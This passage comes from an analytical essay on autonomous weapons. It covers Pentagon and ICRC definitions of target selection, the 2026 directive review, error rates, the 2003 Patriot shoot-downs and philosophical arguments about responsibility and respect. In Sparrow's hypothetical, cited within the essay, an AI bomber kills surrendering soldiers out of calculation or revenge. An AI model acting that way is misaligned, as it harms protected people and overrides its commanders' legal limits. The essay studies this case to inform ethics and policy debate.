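Gubrud's worry also applies to software that isn't part of any weapon. According to NOTUS, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. That averages one attack every 86 seconds. Many officers can work at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, but the pace makes it fair to ask how much of the selection people still do. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes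 treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

Requiring a person to select the target does not ensure that anyone properly checks what it is. NOTUS also reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that their records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date.

Heather Roff, who compiled the database of 284 weapon systems, objects to the word "select", which may mean no more than "detect". In that sense, a missile that locks on after launch selects its own target, because its seeker distinguishes the tank from the trees and rocks around it. The Pentagon's distinction then no longer separates the two categories. If selecting instead means deciding that something should be attacked, then arguably even the patrolling robot selects nothing, since its commander decided beforehand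 that it should shoot whoever matched a certain description.

Scharre and Horowitz avoid the problem with their own definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if it is meant to engage targets that no human has specifically decided to engage. The test is what a person decided, so it doesn't matter whether what the seeker does counts as selecting. The lock-on missile is therefore not autonomous, but the patrolling robot is, since its commander never decided to shoot this particular man. I think the reply succeeds, but it depends entirely on what counts as a specific decision, and the scattered tanks show how uncertain that can be.

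The Pentagon has moved in the other direction by revising its definition of target selection. Its 2012 directive defined selection as the determination that a target "is to be engaged", which plainly describes a decision. The 2023 text defines it as the "identification" of a target "for engagement". But a semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets by itself. Only the words "for engagement" now separate what the machine may do from what the operator must do, so Roff's objection applies more strongly to the revised text than to the original.

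The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), referred to a "human operator". The 2023 version also shortened this to "operator", but the change matters less than it might seem to because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

### From the mine to the machine that learns

The ICRC's definition is almost the same as the Pentagon's. The ICRC considers a weapon autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, so that its user does not choose the specific target.

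A mine meets this description, with weight on a plate as its target profile, and the ICRC makes no exception for it, so its definition is more consistent than the Pentagon's policy. The ICRC's definition covers the last two weapons in the table, but not the laser-guided missile or the one that locks on to the tank by the barn. The missile fired at a column is harder to place, because the ICRC has no equivalent of the "specific target group".

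Other definitions are much narrower. British military doctrine used to reserve "autonomous" for systems that understand what their commanders want to achieve, and China has proposed that an autonomous weapon should count as unacceptable only if, among other things, it can learn and develop beyond what people expect. Such definitions clearly exclude mines, but they might also exclude a robot with fixed software that shot everyone carrying a rifle. A government that used one of them could condemn autonomous weapons and still build all five weapons in the table.

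An older distinction between automatic and autonomous machines underlies these definitions. Scharre and Horowitz describe a scale that engineers and writers use to rank machines by complexity. An automatic machine, such as a mine, responds to a simple trigger. An automated one follows a longer set of rules, and an autonomous one directs itself towards a goal in ways its users may not understand in detail. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that the boundaries are unclear, and they define autonomous weapons by the task the machine performs rather than by its intelligence.

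If the question is who selects the target, it seems better to group the mine with the robot. The mine's simplicity does not mean that a person selected the lorry it blows up. Its fuse did less to select the lorry than a clever robot would have done, but the soldier who laid it did no more than the robot's commander would have. Anyone who excuses the mine because it is simple and therefore predictable is using a different criterion from who selects the target.

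### The 2026 review of the directive

Even the 2023 revision changed little of substance. Horowitz told reporters it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the new text was not radically different, and considered it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns about these weapons.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The memorandum aims to speed up the military's use of AI, and it also calls for AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. A weapon that an operator can only watch and stop might meet that definition, so the definition does not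 require a person to select each target.

No news report of a new text seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. Nobody outside the Pentagon can say what a revision would change. The Pentagon may have issued one without publicity, as in April it approved a new doctrine on how the armed forces choose their targets and did not publish it.

Bloomberg's reporters saw that doctrine. According to their account, as relayed in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, it describes humans as initiating actions in current practice and anticipates systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both can be true, since the official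 was describing present systems and the doctrine was describing possible future ones.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that he feared the Pentagon would change its policy too fast, and that taking people out of the decision to kill would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz was less worried about the revision because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role into law. Just Security recommends a narrower change: the Pentagon should explain how tightly an operator must define a specific target group, which would at least settle the case of the scattered tanks.

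The Pentagon is preparing for many more uncrewed weapons. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports obtaining a memo of 30 November that calls for the new command to reach its first stage of readiness by October 2027. "Autonomous" in its name covers drones and robots in general, and the memo does not settle who would select their targets.

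The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed writing parts of the directive into law. Its draft defence bill for 2027 would make the existing review process statutory, require weapons to record how they selected targets, and set up a register of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill this text is based on, is in line to chair the committee when Democrats take control in January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

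The Senate's draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and stop it. The directive recognises supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon but does not require all autonomous weapons to be supervised. Under the draft, the munition that searches for tanks could apparently still select its own targets, but its makers would have to explain how an operator could stop it after the enemy had jammed the radio link.

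## Does the difference lie in how far the user can foresee what will be hit?

Anyone who fires a weapon has to judge beforehand whether the attack is lawful, which requires some idea of what the weapon will hit, where and when. The crew of a homing missile usually have that idea, while the user of a robot that patrols and fires for weeks usually does not. Foresight also explains why it matters who selects the target, since people who choose a target normally know something about it. Foresight is a fairly good standard for judging weapons, but it does not separate munitions from robots, because most mines fail it and some robots could meet it.

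### What the user has to know

In its 2026 legal paper, the ICRC argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates it, because nobody makes a legal judgement after that. Lawyers disagree about this, but states already treat mines in a similar way. Under the CCW's rules, several duties that normally govern attacks apply as soon as a soldier lays a mine.

The facts may change between activation and strike. A farmhouse that served as a command post may be a home again. The number of civilians nearby depends on the place and the hour, and the military advantage of a strike may change too, so a user who doesn't know where or when the weapon will strike can hardly weigh the harm to civilians against that advantage. A loose target profile makes this even harder, because a profile for the utility trucks that enemy soldiers drive would also fit trucks full of fleeing families.

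The user must also understand what the weapon's sensor measures, how darkness or bad weather affects it, and how the enemy might deceive it. The ICRC calls using a weapon without this knowledge "tantamount to blind firing". That seems right even if the weapon happens to hit a tank, since the user had no good reason to expect it would.

In November 2026 the ICRC again described autonomous weapons as "unpredictable". An Associated Press report carried by WFTV (2026) contrasted them with a bullet, which follows a distinct and predictable path. The contrast is helpful, but it matters more whether the user can predict what the weapon will hit. Nobody can predict the path of a homing missile either, because it depends on how the target tries to escape, yet the crew may know very well what the missile will hit.

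### The Red Cross's proposed bans and limits

On 12 May 2021 the ICRC (2021) proposed that states adopt new binding rules. The rules would:

1. ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning any whose design or manner of use prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects;
2. ban autonomous weapons that apply force against people, whether by design or in use;
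3. restrict all other autonomous weapons through a combination of four kinds of limit.

| Limit on | What the ICRC has in mind | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, military radars and warships | The target is unlikely to become civilian before the strike |
| Duration, area and scale | A short time, a confined area and few strikes | Less can change after activation |
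| Situation | Places without civilians, such as the high seas away from shipping lanes and fishing areas, or a fenced military compound | A mistaken strike is less likely to hit a civilian |
| Supervision | An operator who can intervene in time and switch the weapon off | Somebody may be able to stop a strike that nobody foresaw |

According to the ICRC, armed forces already observed most of these limits in 2021. They generally used autonomous weapons against military objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under supervision. The ICRC knew of none in use against people except anti-personnel mines. In a 2026 paper, it warns that armed forces are loosening these limits and adds that some weapons may need to destroy or disable themselves.

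The ban on targeting people rests partly on the limits of what a user can foresee. A tank remains a military object all day, but a soldier gains legal protection the moment he surrenders or a wound leaves him defenceless. No way of surrendering is universally recognised. According to the 2026 paper, Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, whereas Canada and the United States regard it as an offer to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier laying down his rifle may look much like one about to raise it. The ICRC also has an ethical objection, which would remain even if machines recognised surrender perfectly.

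The ICRC accepts that all autonomous weapons are unpredictable to a degree, and it would ban only those whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" foresee. It gives no figure for how much unpredictability is too much, so states would have to agree on a threshold. This is still a better answer to the continuity argument than merely asserting that autonomous weapons are different, because the ICRC identifies the difference that matters, which is how far people can foresee a weapon's effects.

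They may find that hard. According to Reaching Critical Will, some participants at talks in early 2026 complained that a draft text omitted language on predictability and reliability that states had already agreed on. On 21 November, after the Geneva conference had failed to open negotiations on a binding treaty, the ICRC repeated its call for both bans, A News reported.

### How a small error rate grows

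Limits on time and area matter because the more non-targets a seeker examines, the more likely it is to mistake at least one for a target. If it has a 1% chance of mistaking each non-target, and each mistake is independent of the others, the chance that it examines *n* non-targets without a mistake is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The 1% is an illustration, not a measurement of any real weapon.

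| Non-targets examined before a true target | Chance that a single-use munition strikes one of them | Average number of wrongful attacks by a reusable robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 5 |

An ordinary homing missile is usually close to the top row, because its crew have aimed it at a target and its seeker has little else to examine. In the bottom row, the same seeker searches a busy district and almost certainly attacks something else before it reaches a tank. To bring that risk back down to 2%, the designers would have to cut the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 25,000.

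The munition destroys itself in its first wrongful attack, but the robot carries on and, if it has enough ammunition and nobody stops it, makes five such attacks on average (500 × 0.01). Whether a machine survives its own attack matters morally here, though it seemed trivial when considered alone, because reuse removes the limit that self-destruction puts on the harm from one activation. A commander could do as much damage by launching five munitions, but he would have chosen how many to launch.

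Real mistakes are rarely independent. A seeker that mistakes one refrigerated lorry for a missile launcher will probably do the same with the next. A robot might examine 500 non-targets on each outing, make no mistakes on 99 outings, and misread all 500 as targets on the hundredth. It would still average five wrongful attacks per outing, but a user who had watched the first 99 would have had no warning.

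### Mines, the Harpy and a locked yard

A mine's simplicity, which people cite to excuse it, makes only the fuse predictable. Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's weapons unit, pointed out in an AFP interview that whoever lays an anti-personnel mine cannot know whether a fighter or a civilian will step on it (Boursorama, *Robots tueurs*, 2026). An anti-tank mine might pass the test of foreseeability if it lies in a fenced and guarded field and the army removes it after a week, but most mines fail that test.

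Bolton, Nash and Moyes, who campaign for limits on weapons, also put land mines and armed robots in the same category, but for a different reason. They object to any automated violent response to a signal, whether from the pressure of a foot or a shape on an infrared sensor. On their view, better foresight would not make such a response acceptable.

How well a Harpy's user can foresee what it will hit depends on where the user sends it. Over open sea, if the only radars of the chosen type belong to enemy warships, the user can be fairly confident about what it will strike, even without knowing which ship. The user would still have to check for neutral vessels with similar equipment. Near a port, the Harpy is much riskier. According to HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Gisel warned that a munition that searches for radars might strike one on infrastructure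 that civilians also use. He considered the risks of automatic missile defence on the high seas relatively limited.

Suppose soldiers search an ammunition yard, lock its gates and leave an armed robot inside for an hour, programmed to fire at anyone who enters. They may foresee the robot's targets better than a pilot who fires a missile at a distant radar blip. A curious teenager might still climb the fence, and an attacker might surrender, so the yard would need good barriers and somebody watching. The ICRC would ban this robot anyway because it shoots people. If the robot fired only at incoming drones, it could comply with both proposed bans and all four limits.

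The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (August 2026) says that users "likely will not know who or what will be struck". The word "likely" makes this more accurate than saying that users can never know, because a user who controls the area can know a good deal.

Judging by foresight therefore means judging particular uses of a weapon rather than the weapon alone. *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, supports discussions of this kind with 43 scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. It gives governments legal questions to work through but no answers. The drawback of judging particular uses is that outsiders can rarely find out what a Harpy's user knew about the shipping in the area, whereas they can see the weapon itself in a parade.

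### The Patriot accidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing Kevin Main, David Williams and Nathan White (MIT Technology Review, *Preventing "Fratricide"*, 2005). In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

The Patriot batteries had classified one jet as a missile that homes on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic system friendly aircraft use to identify themselves had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Batteries also got little information from other radars, and could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

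The Board also criticized Patriot's operating procedure, which was largely automatic, and the Army's training of operators to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack with no time to deliberate. But in Iraq, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights, so friendly aircraft far outnumbered real targets. The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

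Accounts differ on what to blame for the Tornado's loss. Aviation Week reported that US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the jet and said the Patriot crew had followed procedure. The AI Incident Database includes a press account of the Royal Air Force inquiry that also calls the transponder the fundamental flaw, but adds that the crew was inexperienced and had no direct link to its battalion headquarters. SpaceNews wrote that the Board found Patriot had too much autonomy, which goes a little beyond the Board's words. The Board described a complex chain of failures and said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

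Automation was therefore only one cause among several, but the accidents are still a reason to doubt how well users can foresee what will be hit. Commanders knew where the batteries were, what they were supposed to shoot at, and that nearly everything in the sky was friendly, which is more than most users of a roaming robot would know. Yet they failed to prevent the system from treating a friendly jet as a missile, and human supervisors did not correct the mistake in time. An operator who has learned to trust the software may approve its errors as well as its correct decisions.

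Consistent with the calculation above, the Board noted that Patriot batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could cause a death. Two shoot-downs in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, a rate that testers could easily miss. But the Board judged that the system had certainly or probably stopped all nine missiles, and called its missile defence a substantial success.

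### What machine learning adds

Engineers wrote the rules by which Patriot classified aircraft. With machine learning, developers instead give a program many labelled pictures, some of tanks and some of other things, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers mostly match the labels. Nobody writes down what counts as a tank, and the developers may not know which features the program relies on. If most of the tanks in the pictures stood on bare earth, the program may partly be recognising bare earth, and people may not notice until it classifies a tractor in a ploughed field as a tank.

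A soldier who lays a mine doesn't know what will come along, but he knows how the fuse will respond. Someone who uses a weapon with learned recognition may not know either of these things. The ICRC's 2021 paper treats uncertainty about how the weapon will respond as an additional kind of unpredictability. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) called image-recognition algorithms "brittle" because they can fail unpredictably in real conditions and opponents can manipulate them.

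Before anyone uses a program, its developers can stop it from learning further, so that the same picture always produces the same answer. This makes testing more useful, but a camera on a battlefield rarely records exactly the same picture as a camera in a test. The ICRC's 2026 paper raises particular concern about weapons that continue to learn after activation, because they might start to attack in circumstances their users never anticipated. It raises a similar concern about complex swarms, whose members affect one another's behaviour, so that a commander could only estimate the probability of each outcome. It concludes that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature, which would make them unlawful everywhere.

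Every gunner relies on probabilities, so relying on them cannot be enough to condemn a weapon. The better objection is that the probabilities may be wrong. An error rate measured in summer may not hold in snow, or after the enemy learns to paint lorries in a pattern that confuses the software. The problem is worse if the software changes after activation, because the tests were done on an earlier version.

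The field evidence is weaker than these arguments. GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, states that autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants in complex urban settings. This is a general judgement, not a measured error rate. In Ukraine, a person still chooses the target for most drones, so many of the mistakes there may not come from the software.

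The Russian drone whose autonomy Robert Sparrow questioned is another doubtful example. According to Kurir's *SVET STRAHUJE OD NOVOG ORUŽJA KOJE SAMO BIRA METE I UBIJA*, which relays a Guardian report, what appears to be the same drone was probably heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 when it hit a wall, and the fragments killed three people. If the account is right, the drone missed its target, as an older guided weapon might have, rather than mistaking the victims for one, so the deaths are little evidence of how well it recognised targets.

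Without error rates from combat, nobody outside the armed forces can say how often learned target recognition fails. For the same reason, confident claims that it outperforms people are poorly supported.

### Are soldiers and shells any more predictable?

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that armies have never been able to foresee everything. Unguided shells stray, and soldiers panic, disobey orders or misread a situation, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

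The comparison with shells is weak. A gunner doesn't know exactly where a shell will land, but he knows where he aimed and roughly how far shells from that gun stray, so he can check what lies within that distance. A machine that searches for targets can make a mistake anywhere in its search area where something resembles a target, perhaps in a school car park many kilometres from the nearest tank. The law already forbids gunners to fire into a town without aiming at a particular military objective, so the fact that some do it cannot justify a robot that does the same.

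Soldiers are a harder case, because a commander who sends out a patrol doesn't know whom it will shoot, or whether it will shoot anyone, yet nobody considers patrols unlawful for that reason. The commander doesn't need to foresee each shot, because a soldier will be there to judge the situation, and the law binds that soldier too. If nobody will be there, the person who activates the weapon must judge in advance. So foresight is still needed, but only as a substitute for human judgement at the time of the attack.

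Demanding more predictability from machines than from people is also reasonable. The ICRC (2019) noted that safety standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for predictability, supervision and operating limits, although human workers and drivers are not very predictable themselves. One reason may be that machines can repeat a mistake on a much larger scale. A thousand robots with the same software could all make the same mistake about one kind of lorry on the same day, whereas a frightened soldier misjudges a single situation.

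The ICRC rejects the claim that autonomous weapons would follow the law better than humans. In a 2021 paper, it argues that the proper comparison is between people attacking targets they have chosen and people using weapons against targets they have not specifically chosen. It adds that autonomous weapons reduce precision, because their users know less about the eventual target. This argument is persuasive about legal duties, since people have to obey the law and weapons cannot, but less so about harm. Whether soldiers or machines would kill more civilians in a particular street is a question of fact, which nobody can answer just by describing how the weapon works. If realistic tests showed that the machine made fewer mistakes there than a patrol, even when the enemy tried to fool it, a commander could expect it to cause fewer wrongful deaths. On foresight alone, he would then have good reason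 to send it.

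## Is it wrong in itself for a machine to choose whom to kill?

Some people would refuse to send the machine even if it made fewer mistakes than the patrol, because they think no machine should choose whom to kill. Philosophers have defended that view with arguments about responsibility for the deaths, respect for the victims, the reasons behind a killing and a soldier's freedom to hold fire. These arguments can be tested on three familiar munitions: a land mine, a homing missile that picks one warship out of several, and an artillery shell that gunners fire at a position they cannot see. If an argument counts equally against one of these munitions and an armed robot, anyone who relies on it must also reject that munition or identify another difference between the two.

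### Who is responsible for the deaths?

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft with a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it may want revenge for robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

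1. An army may use a weapon only if it is fair to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It is unfair to blame the designers, since the machine learns from experience and makes choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. It is unfair to blame the commander, since his orders did not determine what the machine chose to do.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine, since nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
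5. Therefore no army may use such a weapon.

Sparrow defends premise 1 by arguing that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened. He allows for freak accidents, since the premise rules out a weapon only if it typically causes deaths for which nobody is responsible. On premise 4, he adds that a machine whose suffering mattered enough to count as punishment would be a person, so an army that sent it into battle to spare human soldiers would only be risking a different kind of soldier.

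Sparrow compares machines that choose whom to kill to child soldiers, who make real decisions but are too immature to be blamed for them. An army could declare that the commander is responsible for whatever the robot does. Sparrow sees no other practical solution, but he thinks it risks punishing officers for something they could not control.

In Sparrow's view, a weapon that merely pursues its target after launch raises no ethical question that other long-range weapons don't already raise. If a shell lands in the wrong place, the officer who ordered the shot accepted that risk and is responsible. Anti-personnel mines, however, violate premise 1, because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed.

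Sparrow's verdict on mines does not quite follow from the rest of his argument. He says that when something without a will of its own contributes to a death, any responsibility lies with whoever put it there. A mine has no will, so it seems fair to blame the person who laid it. Sparrow apparently objects that this person did not care whom it would kill. That is a good objection to mines, but it concerns the user's attitude and would apply equally to someone who carelessly set a very simple robot loose in a town.

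The argument also does not apply to most of the robots that armies can build today. Sparrow's bomber has something like beliefs, desires and values, and can revise them, whereas a patrolling robot with fixed software that fires at anyone carrying a rifle has none. In later work Sparrow describes a spectrum of autonomy, with anti-personnel mines at one end and human beings at the other. The interesting weapons lie in between, and are complex enough that even when they work perfectly, their users cannot be sure what they will attack or why. Phalanx, the ship's gun, is not that complex. But Sparrow also suspects that his argument about responsibility needs a more demanding kind of autonomy than the weapons in between have, so it would apply mainly to machines that do not yet exist.

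### Is there really nobody to blame?

Michael Robillard concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us" in *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), a blog post based on his article *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017). He argues in the article that it is incoherent to imagine a machine that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. If the machine really decides, we should hold it responsible. Otherwise, people made the decisions when they designed and deployed it, and they are responsible.

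This seems right for present machines. It is less convincing as a claim about all possible machines, because children appear to make genuine decisions without being fully responsible for them, as Sparrow's comparison was meant to show. Nor does it follow that using the robot is acceptable, just as human responsibility for poison gas does not make its use acceptable. Leveringhaus, in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018), also describes such robots as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers made, but treats whether this is moral as a separate question.

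Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the comparison with child soldiers to argue against Sparrow. They accept that nobody may be fully responsible when young children kill, if their parents could not have foreseen it. But Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, is plainly responsible for the people those children killed. Adults who arm someone who isn't competent to use a weapon are at least negligent, and the child's partial competence doesn't excuse them. On this view, the commander who sends out Sparrow's bomber is in the same position, because he could have kept it on the ground even though he could not control its choice.

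That is a strong reply if the commander had reason to expect an atrocity. If years of testing had given him no such reason, it is harder to call him negligent, and Simpson and Müller need a second argument. They compare robots to other engineered systems, which have a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability that the builders owe to the people at risk. If a bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton lorry over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. But if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, perhaps nobody is to blame, because building every bridge to withstand such a flood would be wasteful.

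One failure is not always enough to judge whether a product met its standard. If a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in up to one patient in 1,000, one patient's hallucinations could occur whether or not the drug meets that limit. The company is responsible for the harm and may owe compensation, but it has not necessarily done wrong by selling the drug. Simpson and Müller would treat armed robots the same way. Governments would set the required reliability, engineers would have to achieve it, and commanders would have to keep the robots within the conditions they were designed for. Even if they all did so, some civilians might die without anyone being to blame.

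An obvious objection is that civilians never agreed to this risk. The side with the robots protects its own soldiers and leaves the enemy's civilians exposed to the machines. Simpson and Müller answer with an example, adapted from the philosopher James Lenman, about ways to protect 20 million people from some danger.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
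| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Protect most people at the expense of a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Remove the risk for half and halve it for the rest | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Protecting most people by exposing a million others to five times their original danger saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it is unfair to make the million bear that danger for the others' benefit. The last policy benefits people unequally but makes nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think using robots would resemble it if robots put enemy civilians at less risk than an entirely human army would. They also require the risk to be as low as technology allows.

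This second requirement may bring a person back into the decision. If a robot would kill fewer civilians when someone checked each target, and checking were feasible, then a robot that worked without the check would not meet the standard. There is also no record of robots in combat comparable to what engineers know about the strength of concrete and the history of a river. These are reasons to doubt that today's robots would qualify, but they do not show that no machine ever could.

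Simpson and Müller accept a weapon that regularly kills civilians without anyone being to blame, which Sparrow finds intolerable. Artillery also does this, even when its crews take every reasonable care. Anyone who wants to ban robots for this reason would have to explain why armies may keep their artillery.

Marc Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest another solution: a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for the robots beforehand. This would give the relatives someone to blame, and it might make that person more careful. But volunteering to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty, just as offering to serve a murderer's sentence doesn't make an innocent man a murderer. Sparrow also thought the relatives were entitled to a reason for the death, and a general who signed a form months earlier may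 not be able to give them one.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that so many people may find armed robots odious partly because there is no one to punish. But in the experiment with two drones over a village, promising to hold officers accountable made no significant difference to people's choices.

### Does it disrespect the person killed?

Sparrow's later argument starts from an idea of the philosopher Thomas Nagel, that even enemies in war must treat each other as persons.

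1. Someone who kills in war must relate to the victim as a person, by recognising what makes him a legitimate target or what should protect him.
2. When a machine chooses the victim, nobody relates to him in this way.
3. Therefore it is wrong to let a machine choose, even if it chooses a lawful target.

Sparrow himself sees the difficulty with premise 2. One can describe the robot as a tool with which a commander kills people he has not identified. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know who is there either. When a soldier lays a mine, it is not yet settled who the victim will be. If the officer and the soldier can still show their victims the necessary respect, so can the robot's commander. If they cannot, the argument rules out the mine, the missile and the shell along with the robot.

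Sparrow therefore rests his case instead on what the use of robots expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. Which acts show contempt depends partly on convention. Sparrow argues that if most people regard sending a robot to kill someone as contemptuous, then it is contemptuous, and that is enough to justify a ban. He admits that this makes the case weaker than many critics would like. The evidence for such a convention is also mixed, since most American respondents in one survey saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a remote-controlled drone and being killed by an autonomous one.

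*Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, calls the distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones illusory, and concludes that it cannot support a moral difference. This is a serious objection to Sparrow's original argument but a weaker one to the appeal to convention, because two acts can be physically alike yet mean different things to the people who see them.

Peter Asaro, who founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with Sparrow and two others, bases a similar argument on human rights.

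1. Nobody may take a human life without a considered and informed human decision about it, in each use of force.
2. A person may delegate this decision only to another human being who can take responsibility for it.
3. A machine that starts an attack by itself acts without such a decision.
4. Therefore such a machine is unacceptable, however accurate it is.

Asaro compares letting a machine choose whom to kill with letting a computer replace judges in court. He would oppose replacing them even if the computer reached fewer wrong verdicts, because a defendant is entitled to have a person consider whether the rule fits the case. Having someone press a button would not be enough for Asaro either, because that person would also need time, training and information. His standard is stricter than the Pentagon's, under which an operator who taps "yes" counts as having selected the target.

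But soldiers do not hold a trial before they shoot, and a gunner who shells a trench doesn't judge each man in it separately. If Asaro's principle requires somebody to think about each victim individually, it rules out nearly all artillery and bombing. If it requires only that somebody decide on each attack, knowing roughly who will be there, it permits the shell, and also the missile if its crew judged every ship in the group to be a proper target. It would still rule out the mine and the robot that patrols and shoots, because no person decides on each attack.

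The less demanding reading is more plausible. It draws almost the same line as asking whether a person selected the target, but Asaro adds that the line matters because the victim had a right to have a person decide. Defenders of his view would have to reject using the Harpy to hunt for radars with crews beside them, and all mines that can kill people. Asaro recognises that mines, some guided missiles and automatic defences may already lack the human decision he demands, but he doesn't think this is a reason to allow more such weapons.

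### Does the killer need the right reasons?

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Jay Strawser (2015) object to the way a machine would reach its decision. As Robillard summarises them in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, they claim that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a code and that autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons.

1. Moral judgement in war requires more than following rules that somebody could write down in full.
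2. A machine can only process information according to its program. It may give the right answer, but it cannot act for the reasons that make the answer right.
3. Whoever decides to kill must do so for the right reasons.
4. Therefore machines should not decide to kill.

Premise 1 on its own is mostly a warning about mistakes. Sparrow similarly warns that telling murder from lawful killing depends on ideas such as intention, legitimacy and justice, which he doubts a computer could apply. But with machine learning, a program can learn to imitate human judgements without anybody writing down the rules. If it imitated them well enough, the complaint about mistakes would disappear, though the complaint about reasons would remain.

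Suppose a soldier joined the army because he enjoys killing, but shoots only lawful targets. Many people would think there was something wrong with what he does, although his victims are no worse off than if a conscientious soldier had shot them. The comparison with a robot is imperfect, because the soldier has a bad reason for killing, whereas the robot, like a mine, a missile or a shell, has no reason at all.

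Defenders of the argument can reply that munitions don't need reasons because their users have reasons. The gunners shell the position because enemy troops are there, and the missile's crew would have had the same reason to sink any of the ships. But a robot's user can have reasons too. If a commander orders a robot to destroy every tank in an empty desert during a battle, his reason for attacking tanks in general seems to cover each tank the robot finds.

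The commander's reasons stop applying to the robot's attacks when a particular case calls for a new judgement. If one tank's crew have climbed out and raised their hands, his original reason for attacking is gone, and the robot cannot supply a better one. A mine in a road has the same defect when a school bus arrives. So the argument distinguishes between tasks more clearly than between robots and munitions. It is strongest against weapons, robots or mines, that operate among people whose status may change, and weak against a machine that hunts warships far from civilians.

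### The soldier who decides not to fire

A soldier can choose to spare a lawful target. In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay that gives his personal view rather than ICRAC's, Mark Gubrud (2012) fears that machines would end such restraint on a larger scale too. People who are fighting can decide that enough blood has been spilled and stop, but machines would go on killing according to programs that contain only the goals of armies and the laws of states.

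Hunter Cantrell (2021), in *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, groups the loss of mercy with worries about dignity under the heading of "agency". Put as an argument, the worry is this:

1. People who fight can show mercy to an enemy or refuse an order, even when killing would be lawful.
2. This freedom is valuable. It saves some lives, and it limits what leaders can make an army do.
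3. A machine that decides to fire removes that freedom from the moment of killing.
4. Therefore something of moral importance is lost whenever such a machine replaces a soldier.

The conclusion is that something is lost, which is weaker than saying that every use is wrong. Cantrell thinks the arguments from agency and responsibility justify regulation but not a ban.

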